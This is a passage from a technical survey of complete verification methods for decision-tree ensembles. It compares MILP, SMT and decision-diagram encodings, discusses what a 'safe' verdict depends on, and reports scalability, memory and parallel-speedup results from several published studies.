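The maximum is 4, which proves f ≤ 5. Without the constraint p₅ ≤ p₆, the solver could set p₅ = 1 and p₆ = 0 and reach 7, the per-tree bound. The constraint encodes the fact that a number at most 5 is also at most 6, which the per-tree bound does not take into account.

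MILP solvers typically use branch and bound. They first let the binary variables take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier and gives an upper bound on the true maximum. If a variable comes out fractional, the solver creates one subproblem in which it is 0 and another in which it is 1, and bounds each. It discards any subproblem whose bound is no better than the best whole-number solution found so far. Branch and bound resembles abstraction refinement, but it fixes one split at a time rather than a whole tree, and each bound uses all the constraints. For the small ensemble, the fractional maximum is already 4, so the solver doesn't need to branch.

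Branch and bound has a valid upper bound at every stage, so the user still has one after stopping it early. Veritas, from Devos and colleagues, also has this property.

To find the nearest counterexample, Kantchelian and colleagues minimise the distance from the original input while requiring the output to change sign. For each feature, the distance depends only on which interval between thresholds the new value lies in, so the solver can compute it from the split variables. The ℓ∞ norm needs one extra variable, which must be at least as large as the change in every feature. If ε is fixed in advance, the solver only has to decide whether a counterexample exists within that distance, which *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* describes as potentially much easier.

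Extra constraints can also exclude inputs that never occur. Suppose K yes-or-no features record which of K categories an item belongs to, so exactly one of them is 1. If pᵢ is 1 when xᵢ < 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the constraint p₁ + … + p_K = K − 1 enforces this. The solver then can't return a counterexample in which an item belongs to two categories.

### Encoding an ensemble as a logical formula

An SMT solver returns "sat", together with values that satisfy the formula, or "unsat" if there are none. The verifier therefore asks for an input that breaks the property. Sato, Kuruma and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges*, write the question as

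F = F_M ∧ ¬φ ∧ ρ,

where F_M describes the model, φ is the property and ρ describes the input region. If F is unsatisfiable, no input in the region violates φ. If F is satisfiable, the solver's values are a counterexample.

Kumar describes each tree with if-then-else terms. The term ite(c, a, b) equals a if the condition c is true and b otherwise. For the small ensemble and f ≤ 5, the formula is

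y = ite(x1 ≤ 5, 3, 0) + ite(x1 ≤ 6, 0, 3) + ite(x2 ≤ 5, 1, 0)
∧ 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 10 ∧ 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 10 ∧ y > 5.

The solver returns "unsat", so the property holds. With y > 3 in place of y > 5, it returns "sat" and an input such as (2, 2). For deeper trees, the terms are nested, with one ite for each split.

Trees can also be written without if-then-else terms. Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, present VeriGB, which lists one alternative for each leaf. For Tree 1, that gives

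(x1 ≤ 5 ∧ w₁ = 3) ∨ (x1 > 5 ∧ w₁ = 0),

where w₁ is the tree's output. Sato and colleagues use implications instead:

(x1 ≤ 5 → w₁ = 3) ∧ (x1 > 5 → w₁ = 0).

All three forms are equivalent because every input satisfies the conditions for exactly one leaf, though solvers may handle them at different speeds.

To check robustness, VeriGB limits the change in each feature to ε and tests separately, for each rival class q, whether q's score can exceed the original class's score. The input is robust if the solver returns "unsat" for every rival, and the tests can run in parallel. Because the comparison is strict, VeriGB would miss a tie that the deployed model breaks in favour of q. VeriGB can restrict features such as pixel values to whole numbers. It also removes every leaf that no input within the ε limits can reach before it calls the solver, which shortens the formula without changing the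 answer.

Most SMT solvers combine a search over the truth values of the comparisons with a procedure that checks the arithmetic. Suppose the search makes x1 ≤ 5 true and x1 ≤ 6 false. The arithmetic procedure finds the contradiction, and the solver records it so that the search never tries that combination again. An ensemble contains finitely many comparisons, so the search must end. Kumar points out that the decision procedure for this kind of formula (linear arithmetic over the real numbers, without quantifiers) is complete and always terminates.

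A single counterexample may not be enough for an engineer who wants to use the model anyway. Sato and colleagues therefore look for ranges that contain all the violations, so that a filter can send inputs in those ranges to separate software. They start with one counterexample and extend a box around it until the solver finds no more violations next to the box. They then exclude the box from the region and repeat until the solver returns "unsat", which proves that the property holds everywhere in the region outside the boxes.

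On the small ensemble, a filter on x2 ≤ 5 would remove every violation of f ≤ 3. It would also remove the strip where 5 < x1 ≤ 6, which is harmless because f is only 1 there. The method is meant to reduce such waste by dividing the boxes and dropping the parts where the solver finds no violations.

### Compiling an ensemble into a decision diagram

A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents a function of yes-or-no variables as a graph. Each node tests one variable, and its two edges lead to further tests or to a final "true" or "false". The diagram stores identical parts only once and leaves out tests that make no difference. If every path must test the variables in the same fixed order, each function has exactly one such diagram.

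A verifier can therefore build the diagram for the set of all counterexamples and check whether it is the diagram for "false". The check takes constant time, but building the diagram is NP-hard and may need exponential memory.

Paths in an algebraic decision diagram (ADD) can end in any values, so an ADD can represent a tree's output. Suppose x1 and x2 in the small ensemble are whole numbers from 0 to 10, stored as four bits each. Adding the ADDs of the three trees gives a diagram whose paths end in 0, 1, 3 or 4, which proves f ≤ 5. (The unused codes for 11 to 15 add no other values.) Any path that ends in 4 gives a counterexample to f ≤ 3, as long as its bits encode numbers up to 10.

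*Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) applies binary decision diagrams (BDDs) to ensembles that choose actions. In each state, the ensemble scores every action, and the system takes the one with the highest score. The verifier checks whether the system can reach an unsafe state before a goal. Because this depends on a sequence of decisions, the verifier builds a BDD for each action, representing the states in which the ensemble chooses it. It uses these BDDs to compute the next states for a whole set of states at once, and repeats this until it finds an unsafe state or the set stops changing.

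One of the two ways Schubert and Höller build the BDDs is similar to abstraction refinement. The algorithm moves down the trees, keeps track of the current box, and stops when the ensemble can choose only one action in that box. It then converts the box to a BDD and adds it to the set for that action. They prove in Theorem 1 that the resulting sets are exact if the boxes divide up the whole state space, the ensemble chooses the same action throughout each box, and the algorithm assigns that action to the box.

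One of their stopping rules applies when no other action can catch up with the leader. In their example, action 1 leads action 2 by 10 to −3, and two trees remain. The most action 2 can gain on action 1 at any leaf is 7 in one tree and 5 in the other. The total of 12 is less than the lead of 13, so action 1 must win. As with rival classes, bounding the difference between the scores is tighter than bounding each score separately, and separate bounds would not settle this case.

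The other way is to turn each tree into an ADD, add the ADDs, and replace each list of scores with the winning action. Doing this for the whole state space usually took much longer than the search that followed. Schubert and Höller therefore also built the diagrams incrementally, only for the states the search had just reached. The incremental version gave their best results and verified more policies than the earlier method they compared it with.

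The published method works only for integer variables with fixed bounds. Real-valued features would need a different encoding, such as one binary variable per threshold, with the same ordering constraints as in MILP.

### What a "safe" verdict rests on

With abstraction refinement, a "safe" verdict is correct if the boxes cover the region and the bound on each box is valid. The verifier needs only comparisons, intersections and additions, and no external solver, so users must trust little beyond its own code (about 5,000 lines in Silva). VoTE also lets users write property checkers in Python, and a mistake in a checker can make VoTE return Pass when the property is violated.

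With MILP, users have to trust both the encoding and the solver. Kantchelian and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial program that works in floating-point arithmetic and accepts small violations of the constraints. When an input must move below a threshold, they place it 10⁻⁴ beyond the threshold, which is about the size of the solver's tolerance. That distance is small compared with one brightness level in their images, about 0.004 on their scale. But if a property holds or fails by less than the tolerance, the verdict could be wrong. A cautious verifier would add a margin to the solver's proved upper bound and compare the limit c with that total, not with the best solution found.

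SMT solvers such as Z3, which VeriGB uses, can do linear arithmetic with exact fractions, so they need no tolerance. But Z3 is a far larger program than Silva. Some SMT solvers can produce a proof of "unsat" for a separate program to check. Such a proof would show that the formula has no solution, but not that the formula describes the model correctly.

Schubert and Höller use CUDD, a library for decision diagrams. Each leaf of a CUDD ADD can hold only a single number, but a policy needs a list of scores, so Schubert and Höller either build a separate diagram for each action's score or store numbers that refer to a table of score lists. Either way, users must trust this extra code as well as the library. The verdict also depends on a correct description of how each action changes the state.

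Read literally, Silva's peer-reviewed pseudocode omits two steps. It does not check the boxes again after the last split, so in the earlier single-tree example it would report the input as unstable because the score intervals overlap, even though class A wins at both leaves. It also does not cut each leaf box down to the current box, although the accompanying comments show that Ranzato and Zanella intended this step. Neither omission could cause a false "safe" result.

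One of Schubert and Höller's stopping rules has a more serious problem. As printed, it stops the algorithm when the largest lower bound is at least the second-largest upper bound. If action A scores exactly 5 and action B scores between 0 and 10, both bounds are 5, so the algorithm would choose A even though B might score higher. Their text also describes the correct rule, which compares A's lower bound with the upper bounds of the other actions, and the software may well use it.

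Einziger and colleagues define the predicted class with a formula that requires the winning score to be greater than every score, including itself. No class can meet this condition. The formula joins the conditions for the different classes with "or", which leaves the predicted class undetermined and could produce false counterexamples. Changing "or" to "and" without removing the self-comparison would leave no class that fits the formula, so the solver would always return "unsat" and the verifier would report every input as robust. VeriGB's class-by-class version avoids the problem because it compares two scores directly.

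A simple test catches this last kind of error. The user removes the negated property and gives the solver only the model and the input region, F_M ∧ ρ. Every input in the region is a solution, so if the solver returns "unsat", the encoding is wrong.

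## What has completeness cost on ensembles of many deep trees?

Complete verifiers have handled boosted ensembles of 1,000 trees, but those trees were only 4 or 5 levels deep. Some ensembles of a few dozen deeper trees have taken hours to check. Running time can grow roughly exponentially with the number of trees, while the effect of depth sometimes levels off.

### Which measurements can be compared?

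Most of the evidence comes from five sets of experiments. Three measure robustness: *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Ranzato and Zanella's tests of Silva, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's comparison of VoTE with Silva. Sato and colleagues checked limits on a predicted house price. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) searched for places where a model's output jumps and then jumps back.

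| Year | Solver or verifier | Question | Time limit | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | SCIP (MILP) | robustness, six tabular datasets | 12 hours per run when varying model size | AMD EPYC 7543, one core |
| 2025 | Gurobi (MILP) and Z3 (SMT) | glitches anywhere in the input space | 5,000 s per check | not stated |
| 2021 | VoTE and Silva | robustness, MNIST | 60 s per image | Intel Xeon Gold 6130, one core |
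| 2020 | Silva | robustness, MNIST and Sensorless | varies | AMD Ryzen 7 1700X |
| 2019 | Z3 (SMT) | house-price limits | 24 hours per run | Intel Core i7-8700 |

No two rows have the same question, models and processor, so times from different rows are hard to compare. Ratios within a row are more informative. The 2021 comparison between verifiers is the best controlled, because both tools ran on the same models with the same time limit.

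### More trees or deeper trees

The most recent robustness measurements, from *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, cover random forests of 5 to 125 trees with maximum depths of 3 to 9. Verification time grew "exponentially or with some large polynomial" in both the number of trees and the depth. The paper's conclusion mentions only exponential growth, but five values each of tree count and depth are too few to rule out polynomial growth. A forest with a tenth as many trees was 10 to more than 1,000 times faster to verify.

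The perturbation size ε also varied in this experiment, because the algorithm searched for the ε at which attacks succeed on about 10% of each forest's correctly classified inputs. On three of the four datasets plotted, deeper forests had a smaller ε. Smaller regions are usually easier to check, so the time might have risen even faster with depth if ε had stayed fixed.

Ranzato and Zanella's older results use a fixed ε and include deeper trees. In their Sensorless dataset, the task is to pick one of 11 classes from 48 features computed from the electric current of a motor drive. Each feature could change by up to 1% of its range. The tables give Silva's total time in seconds for 10,000 test inputs.

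| Boosted trees | Depth 5 | Depth 6 | Depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6.6 | 8.8 | 12.6 |
| 20 | 36 | 109 | 108 |
| 25 | 142 | 836 | 8,203 |
| 30 | 1,031 | 6,186 | 24,699 |

| Trees in forest | Depth 5 | Depth 10 | Depth 15 | Depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.9 | 20 | 26 | 21 |
| 25 | 6.2 | 63 | 117 | 85 |
| 30 | 20 | 213 | 357 | 532 |
| 35 | 48 | 833 | 1,517 | 1,459 |

Doubling the number of boosted trees from 15 to 30 multiplied the time by about 160 at depth 5 and by nearly 2,000 at depth 7, where the largest model took almost seven hours. On average, each extra tree added about 40% to the time at depth 5 and 66% at depth 7. The growth was uneven. At depth 7, going from 20 to 25 trees multiplied the time by 76, while going from 25 to 30 only tripled it. Each cell describes a single trained model, so one ratio is weak evidence.

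Increasing the depth from 5 to 7 about doubled the verification time for 15 boosted trees but multiplied it by 58 for 25 trees. The limit on the number of leaf combinations helps explain this. Adding a tree multiplies the limit by r, the number of leaves that the region reaches in that tree, whereas adding depth can raise r in every tree at once. Raising r from 2 to 3 in every tree multiplies the limit by about 440 for 15 trees and by about 25,000 for 25, although actual times grow much more slowly.

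In the forests, by contrast, the time with 35 trees rose steeply up to depth 15 and then levelled off, although with 30 trees it rose by another half between depths 15 and 20. Most branches had probably ended before the maximum depth, as in the collision-prediction forests trained without noise. A scikit-learn tree normally stops splitting a leaf once all its training examples belong to one class, and the forests were already 99.9% accurate at depth 15.

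Ranzato and Zanella trained their boosted models with CatBoost, which builds oblivious trees. An oblivious tree uses the same split at every node on a level, so all its branches have the same length. Each extra level doubles the number of leaves, so a tree has 32 leaves at depth 5 and 128 at depth 7.

Silva's results on MNIST also suggest that adding trees increases verification time more than adding depth. For a forest of 25 trees, checking the whole test set took 7 seconds at depth 5, 29 seconds at depth 25 and 35 seconds at depth 50. Doubling the number of trees at depth 25 raised the time from 29 to 874 seconds, even with a limit of one second per image.

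Verification time can also depend on how the forest combines its trees. With 50 trees of depth 5, Silva took 812 seconds when the forest averaged class probabilities and 67 seconds when each tree cast one vote. At depth 25, the two times were almost equal. Leaves in deep trees tend to contain a single class, so averaging and voting give nearly the same scores. Leaves in shallow trees assign probability to several classes, which probably makes near-ties between classes more common.

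### Timeouts with an SMT solver

Sato and colleagues varied the number of trees and their depth separately in XGBoost models that predict house prices from seven features. One property they checked was that the predicted price is always below 10 million. It held for every model they finished checking, and each proof took one call to Z3.

With trees of depth 3, the call took about 1 second for 100 trees, 57 seconds for 180 and 20 hours for 320. With 100 trees, it took 15 seconds at depth 5, 76 minutes at depth 10 and just over 15 hours at depth 14. The next sizes tested, 330 trees at depth 3 and 100 trees at depth 15, exceeded the 24-hour limit.

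Sato and colleagues conclude that the running time depends strongly on the length of the formula. Length seems to be only part of the explanation, because in their own results Z3 finished sooner on 100 trees of depth 14 than on 320 trees of depth 3. The deeper ensemble can have up to 1.6 million leaves and the shallower one at most 2,560, so the deeper ensemble's formula was almost certainly much longer.

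The time also stayed close to 1 second from 100 to 150 trees before rising sharply, perhaps because a crude bound on the price was enough for the smaller models. Each new tree can raise the sum of the trees' largest values, and once that sum passes 10 million, the solver has to search for combinations that cannot occur.

Checking another of their properties, that the price is always above 50,000, timed out from 190 trees onwards. The property was false, and the method was trying to enclose every violation in boxes, which took up to 17,887 solver calls, so the timeout does not show the largest ensemble that Z3 could check. At 180 trees, the method made 2,878 calls and took 23.5 hours. A coarser search, with larger steps and fewer attempts to divide the boxes, finished for up to 220 trees, but its boxes usually covered more of the input space.

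### A few inputs take most of the time

An average time per input can be misleading. On the Sensorless model with 25 boosted trees of depth 7, Silva took 0.82 seconds per input on average. Ranzato and Zanella report that 99.79% of the inputs took less than 30 seconds, but the slowest took about 23 minutes. The slowest tenth of the 10,000 inputs accounted for 99% of the total time, and the rest took about a hundredth of a second each.

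Eight inputs took more than 300 seconds each, and together they used at least 42% of the total time. With 30 trees, 26 inputs took that long, but the slowest took only 14 minutes. So the slowest input for a larger ensemble can take less time than the slowest input for a smaller one.

Oblivious trees may be partly responsible for the slow inputs. Each time the region contains a level's threshold, the number of reachable leaves can double, so the region around an input close to several thresholds can reach many leaves in the same tree. Ranzato and Zanella suggest the large number of reachable leaves as a possible reason for the slowness.

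Because the distribution is so uneven, a time limit can save a lot of computation with little loss of precision in the overall robustness percentage. A 30-second limit on the 25-tree model would have saved at least 3,200 of the 8,203 seconds. It would have left 21 of the 10,000 inputs undecided, so the robustness percentage would have been a range 0.21 percentage points wide. This would suit someone who wants to summarise a test set, but not an engineer who needs a verdict on one of those 21 inputs.

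### Memory

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani ran VoTE and Silva on the same MNIST models and measured time and memory. Each pixel could change by one brightness level. The table gives results for the larger models, with Silva's figure first in each pair.

| Model | Time (s) | Peak memory (MB) | Unsolved images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, 25 trees, depth 10 | 51 / 21 | 4,479 / 96 | 0 / 0 |
| Forest, 50 trees, depth 5 | 1,680 / 1,234 | 52,745 / 67 | 9 / 6 |
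| Forest, 50 trees, depth 10 | 6,664 / 4,101 | 51,344 / 127 | 33 / 20 |
| Forest, 75 trees, depth 5 | 9,710 / 7,860 | 51,328 / 68 | 91 / 84 |
| Boosted, 100 trees, depth 10 | 136 / 83 | 9,591 / 155 | 0 / 0 |
| Boosted, 150 trees, depth 10 | 7,745 / 6,795 | 34,589 / 231 | 73 / 68 |

VoTE was up to 2.4 times faster than Silva, but the difference in memory was far larger. On the 75-tree forest, Silva used about 51 GB, 755 times as much as VoTE's 68 MB, because Silva keeps a growing list of boxes and VoTE does not.

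Silva's memory use peaked at close to 51 GB for three quite different forests, possibly because the 60-second limit restricts how many boxes Silva can create for one image. Without the limit, the hardest images might have needed more memory.

Because of the time limit, the table also gives only a minimum for the time needed to solve every image. On the 75-tree forest, VoTE spent about 5,040 of its 7,860 seconds on the 84 images that it never solved, so the true figure could be many times higher.

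Ranzato and Zanella had earlier found Silva faster than VoTE on nine of ten models, but they ran the tools on separately trained models and with different time limits. For the two largest models, they stopped Silva after 60 seconds per image but gave VoTE seven hours for the whole test set, so a few very hard images could use up much of VoTE's time. The later comparison removed both differences, and VoTE was at least as fast on all ten models.

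### Are forests or boosted trees harder to verify?

The evidence conflicts, even for forests and boosted ensembles with the same number of trees and the same maximum depth.

| Dataset and size | Verifier | Forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 50 trees, depth 10 | VoTE | 4,101 s | 2 s |
| MNIST, 75 trees, depth 5 | VoTE | 7,860 s | 2 s |
| Sensorless, 25 trees, depth 5 | Silva | 6 s | 142 s |
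| Sensorless, 30 trees, depth 5 | Silva | 20 s | 1,031 s |

The choice of verifier does not explain the reversal, because Silva also verified the boosted trees much more easily on MNIST. The libraries were also the same, scikit-learn for the forests and CatBoost for the boosted trees. The data changed, as did the size of the perturbation relative to the gaps between thresholds.

In these four comparisons, the more robust kind of model was also faster to verify. On MNIST, Ranzato and Zanella found that 94% of test images were robust for the boosted model with 50 trees of depth 10, against 30% for the forest. On Sensorless, with 30 trees of depth 5, the figures were 14% for boosted trees and 33% for the forest. This makes sense if robust inputs tend to have a wide margin between the top two classes, because a quick bound can prove them robust without much splitting.

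*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* does not fit this pattern neatly. Its ordinary boosted models were less robust than its ordinary forests on five of six datasets but were among the fastest to verify, while most forests took roughly ten times as long. A model with very little robustness can also be easy to check if the solver quickly finds a counterexample for most inputs. The slowest to check may be models of intermediate robustness, where the answer depends on small differences between many leaf values.

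The study tuned each model separately for accuracy and robustness, so the forests and boosted ensembles had different numbers of trees and different depths. The paper says it is unclear how much of the difference in time comes from size. Its conclusion still describes boosted trees as "by far easier to verify" and suggests that size alone cannot be the cause. The experiment cannot test this suggestion because it never compares forests and boosted ensembles of equal size.

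VoTE's counts of reachable combinations favoured boosted trees at equal size, but the Sensorless results show that this advantage does not always carry over to robustness checks. Neither kind of ensemble is harder to verify in general. An engineer choosing between them can time a verifier on a sample of inputs large enough to include some that are slow to verify.

The training method also affects verification time within each kind. The study compared eight ways of training trees, six of them designed to improve robustness. On a given dataset, the slowest models to verify took about 100 times as long as the fastest. Two of the robust methods for forests trained models quickly, but verifying those models took 10 to 100 times longer than training them. The tuning procedure verifies every candidate model on a validation sample, so verification is repeated many times before there is a final model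 to check.

### Sensitivity on hundreds of trees

The largest ensembles in recent work appear in studies of two questions related to robustness. One, called sensitivity, is whether changing only a chosen set of features, such as a person's age or sex, can change the model's decision. The chosen features can change by any amount.

Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, add a requirement that the model be confident in its output. For a two-class boosted model, the verifier in effect looks for two inputs x and x′ that agree on all the other features and satisfy

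f(x) > g and f(x′) < −g,

where a larger g demands more confidence. In Ahmad and colleagues' example, two loan applicants have the same age and sex but spend 55,000 and 50,000, and the model confidently treats them differently.

The small ensemble assigns the class "high" when f > 2. It is sensitive to x1, because moving x1 from 5 to 5.5 lowers the output from 4 to 1 when x2 is 3. It is not sensitive to x2, because changing x2 alters the output by at most 1 and never moves it across 2.

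Sensitivity checks cover the whole input space because no starting input is given. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking sensitivity is NP-hard even for trees of depth 1, although checking robustness under the ℓ∞ norm is easy for such trees.

Suppose the chosen feature adds either −1 or +1 to the output, and the rest of the ensemble adds a whole number s. The output can change sign only if s is 0. If each of the other features can contribute either nothing or some fixed whole number, deciding whether s can be 0 is a subset sum problem. This difficulty arises even with only one split per feature, but a robustness check avoids it because the starting input already limits what the other features can contribute.

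Ahmad and colleagues encode the trees with pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over true-or-false variables. Their algorithm has a setting that trades precision for speed, so a fast run may not be a complete check. Varshney and colleagues use MILP with several optimisations and report results on ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8, which can have up to 204,800 leaves in total. Their method also handles models with more than two classes. Kumar describes their framework as a combination of MILP and SMT, but in their abstract, Varshney and colleagues attribute the speedup to the MILP optimisations.

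A yes-or-no answer does not show how widespread the sensitivity is. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, divide the input space into small regions and count the sensitive ones. Their tool, XCount, represents the problem as an algebraic decision diagram and splits it into subproblems it can solve separately.

### Glitches, and what made larger models feasible

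Chandra and colleagues define a glitch as three nearby inputs that differ in only one feature, where the output falls and then rises, or rises and then falls, as that feature increases. Its size is the smaller of the two changes in output, divided by the distance between the first and last inputs. For a classifier, their search also requires the middle input to have a different class from the other two.

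The small ensemble has a glitch in x1. With x2 = 3, the output falls from 4 at x1 = 5 to 1 at x1 = 5.5, then returns to 4 at x1 = 6.5. Both jumps are 3 and the distance from the first point to the last is 1.5, so the size of the glitch is 3/1.5 = 2.

Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given size is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. Chandra and colleagues adapt the MILP encoding of Kantchelian and colleagues by making three copies of its variables, one for each input. Their tool, Vikriti, can pass the problem to Gurobi or Z3. The table gives the average time to check one feature, excluding checks that timed out.

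| Model | Trees | Depth | Gurobi | Gurobi timeouts | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 20 | 5 | 0.78 s | 0 | 1,149 s |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 8 | 4.5 s | 0 | all timed out |
| webspam | 100 | 8 | 393 s | 0 | all timed out |
| machine failure | 302 | 8 | 805 s | 0 | all timed out |
| steel plate defects | 500 | 5 | 585 s | 0 | all timed out |
| heart failure | 700 | 5 | 626 s | 0 | all timed out |
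| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | 1,000 | 4 | 216 s | 2 | all timed out |
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6, robust | 1,000 | 5 | 2,195 s | 21 | all timed out |

No single model in the paper had both 1,000 trees and a depth of 8, although the introduction mentions ensembles of "up to 1000 trees, depth 8". The largest ensemble of depth 8 had 302 trees, and the two with 1,000 trees had depths of 4 and 5. The results also apply only to boosted trees. A random forest trained with scikit-learn's default settings has 100 trees and no limit on depth, which makes it very different from any model in the table.

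On the diabetes model, Gurobi was about 1,500 times faster than Z3 on the same query. A plausible reason is that MILP solvers such as Gurobi bound all the trees together, which may also be why the later sensitivity work relies on MILP. Gurobi also normally uses several processor cores while Z3 uses one, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

It also helped that a glitch involves only one feature, because any tree that does not test that feature gives the same output for all three inputs. Their outputs cancel out when the solver computes the jumps, although these trees still affect the predicted class.

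Checking whether a glitch exists is also much easier than finding the largest one. On the diabetes model, Gurobi found a glitch above the minimum size in 0.57 seconds but needed 540 seconds to find the largest. The search for the largest glitch timed out on five of the fifteen models, including one with only 60 trees of depth 3, yet it finished on the 700-tree heart-failure model. When Gurobi runs out of time, it can still return the largest glitch found so far, but without a proof that no larger one exists.

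Searching the whole input space can produce counterexamples that would never occur in practice. Chandra and colleagues' main example is a model that estimates how likely a breast lump is to be malignant. As one measure of cell shape rises from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539, the model's estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.29 and then rises to 0.71. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly. However, the listed inputs include a standard error of −0.6 for the cell radius, and a standard error cannot be negative.

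The glitch is a real property of the model, but no patient could have those measurements. Simple limits on each feature would have excluded this example. Varshney and colleagues go further and steer the search towards examples that resemble the training data, which makes the results more useful to someone reviewing the model. But if a verifier uses such a restriction to rule out counterexamples, its "safe" verdict covers only the inputs that the restriction allows.

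## What does parallel computing gain for each kind of verifier?

Computing sound-only bounds is easier to parallelize than exact search, but complete verifiers can also gain a lot. The complete verifier VoTE, for example, checked one forest 26.5 times faster on 32 processor cores than on one. The speedup depends mainly on how a verifier divides the work, and adding cores soon stops being enough to offset exponential growth in running time.

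### Four ways to divide the work

A verifier can share out any of four kinds of task among its cores:

- Test inputs: each core checks robustness around a different input.
- Parts of one input region: each core checks the whole ensemble on one part, and the property holds if it holds on every part.
- Trees: each core bounds some of the trees over the same region.
- Branches of a search: each core takes some of the cases that come up while a solver or a refinement algorithm is running.

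The per-tree bound adds up each tree's largest reachable leaf value. It involves no search, so it suits all of these except the last. One tree's maximum does not depend on another's, so the cores share only the model and the region, which they only read. The amount of work is also predictable, so a program can divide it roughly equally in advance. At the end, the program only has to add one number per tree.

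On the small ensemble, splitting the square at x1 = 5, as VoTE does, gives two independent checks. The upper bound on f is 4 in each half, so together the checks prove f ≤ 5. Two cores could run one check each and exchange only their verdicts, and six cores could each handle one tree on one half.

Splitting the trees for a single bound among cores rarely saves much time, though. One core can probably process 300 trees of depth 8 in a few milliseconds, so coordinating the cores could use up much of the saving. Giving each core whole test inputs works better. The merged bounds of Chen and colleagues take longer to compute, so parallel computing can save more time on them, but the number of tasks shrinks as the trees merge. With 200 trees merged in pairs, there are 100 independent groups at the first level, 50 at the second and 25 at the third, and the later groups are larger.

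### Different inputs on different cores

A complete verifier can split a test set across cores just as easily, because it can check each image independently. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani ran VoTE on the MNIST test set with one core and then with 32, with a limit of 60 seconds per image.

| Model | 1 core | 32 cores | Speedup | Timeouts, 1 core / 32 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, 25 trees, depth 10 | 21 s | 4 s | 5 | 0 / 0 |
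| Forest, 50 trees, depth 5 | 1,234 s | 84 s | 15 | 6 / 13 |
| Forest, 50 trees, depth 10 | 4,101 s | 249 s | 16 | 20 / 36 |
| Forest, 75 trees, depth 5 | 7,860 s | 296 s | 26.5 | 84 / 95 |
| Boosted, 100 trees, depth 10 | 83 s | 13 s | 6 | 0 / 0 |
| Boosted, 150 trees, depth 10 | 6,795 s | 282 s | 24 | 68 / 79 |

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani call the speedups near-linear, which is fair for the two slowest models, but the two 50-tree forests reached only about half of the ideal speedup.

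The time limit inflates the largest speedup. On 32 cores, VoTE got through the test set for the 75-tree forest 26.5 times faster than on one core, but it solved 11 fewer images. Nearly two-thirds of the one-core time went on images that VoTE failed to solve before the time limit. These timeouts are very easy to parallelise because 32 cores can work through 32 of them at once.

Without a time limit, one slow input can delay the whole run. On the Sensorless model with 25 boosted trees of depth 7, the slowest input took about a sixth of Silva's total time. If each input runs on one core, adding cores could not have made that run more than about 6 times faster.

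Many safety properties do not involve test inputs. For example, VoTE took 634 seconds on one core to prove the weak-left requirement for the one collision-avoidance model that the requirement applied to. Speeding up this proof with more cores would require dividing the input region among them. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe a parallel scheme that allows any division into separate parts, but their 32-core experiment used one region per image.

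### Dividing a single check

An SMT solver's work is harder to divide, because separate cores must either exchange the contradictions they record or rediscover them. Einziger and colleagues say that general SMT formulas are difficult to parallelise efficiently, and they designed VeriGB to divide the question before it reaches the solver. VeriGB tests each rival class in a separate thread, which makes nine threads for handwritten digits and 42 for a dataset with 43 classes of traffic sign.

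Each query compares two scores, so it needs only the trees that contribute to those two classes. The smaller formula should help even on a single core. When a thread finds a counterexample, it stops the others, so an input that is not robust takes only as long as the quickest counterexample. Confirming that an input is robust takes as long as the slowest proof. With two classes there is only one query, so the work cannot be split this way.

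Einziger and colleagues used a virtual machine with 36 cores but did not measure how much the threads helped. With 100 trees of depth 10, 60% to 62.5% of the digit checks were still unresolved after ten minutes. On the traffic signs, only about 1% timed out, even for large models.

Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, divide the input region instead. Their tool, treeck, works as follows:

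1. Remove every branch of the trees that the region cannot reach.
2. Run an SMT solver on what remains, with a time limit.
3. If the solver runs out of time, split the region in two at one of the ensemble's thresholds and return to step 1 with each half.

For each threshold, treeck counts the leaves that become unreachable in either half and picks the threshold with the highest total. On the small ensemble, splitting at x1 = 5 rules out two leaves in the left half and one in the right, for a total of three. Splitting at x1 = 6 also gives three, and splitting at x2 = 5 gives two. treeck therefore splits on x1, the feature on which Trees 1 and 2 conflict.

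The halves are independent, so different machines can work on them. laudv's public code, *treeck*, uses the Python library Dask to distribute the parts over a cluster, where the Z3 solver checks each one. If the user stops early, the results for the finished parts remain valid. A finished part with no counterexample is proved safe, and the unfinished ones show which parts are harder to check.

Devos and colleagues measured the benefit of splitting the region, but not of using more cores. In 50 queries about a model that predicts YouTube view counts, removing unreachable branches and splitting the region eliminated every timeout. In 50 queries about digits, removing unreachable branches cut about 80% of the roughly 5,000 leaves, and the solver then finished without splitting. A robustness check around one image may therefore leave treeck with nothing to run in parallel.

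How the work is divided can matter a great deal even when the number of parallel tasks stays the same. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) presents BoxQTE, a tool that calculates the share of inputs whose predicted class cannot be changed by altering protected attributes, such as sex, and moving the other features slightly. BoxQTE finds the boxes on which the ensemble's output is constant and runs a separate task for each box to look for nearby boxes with the opposite class.

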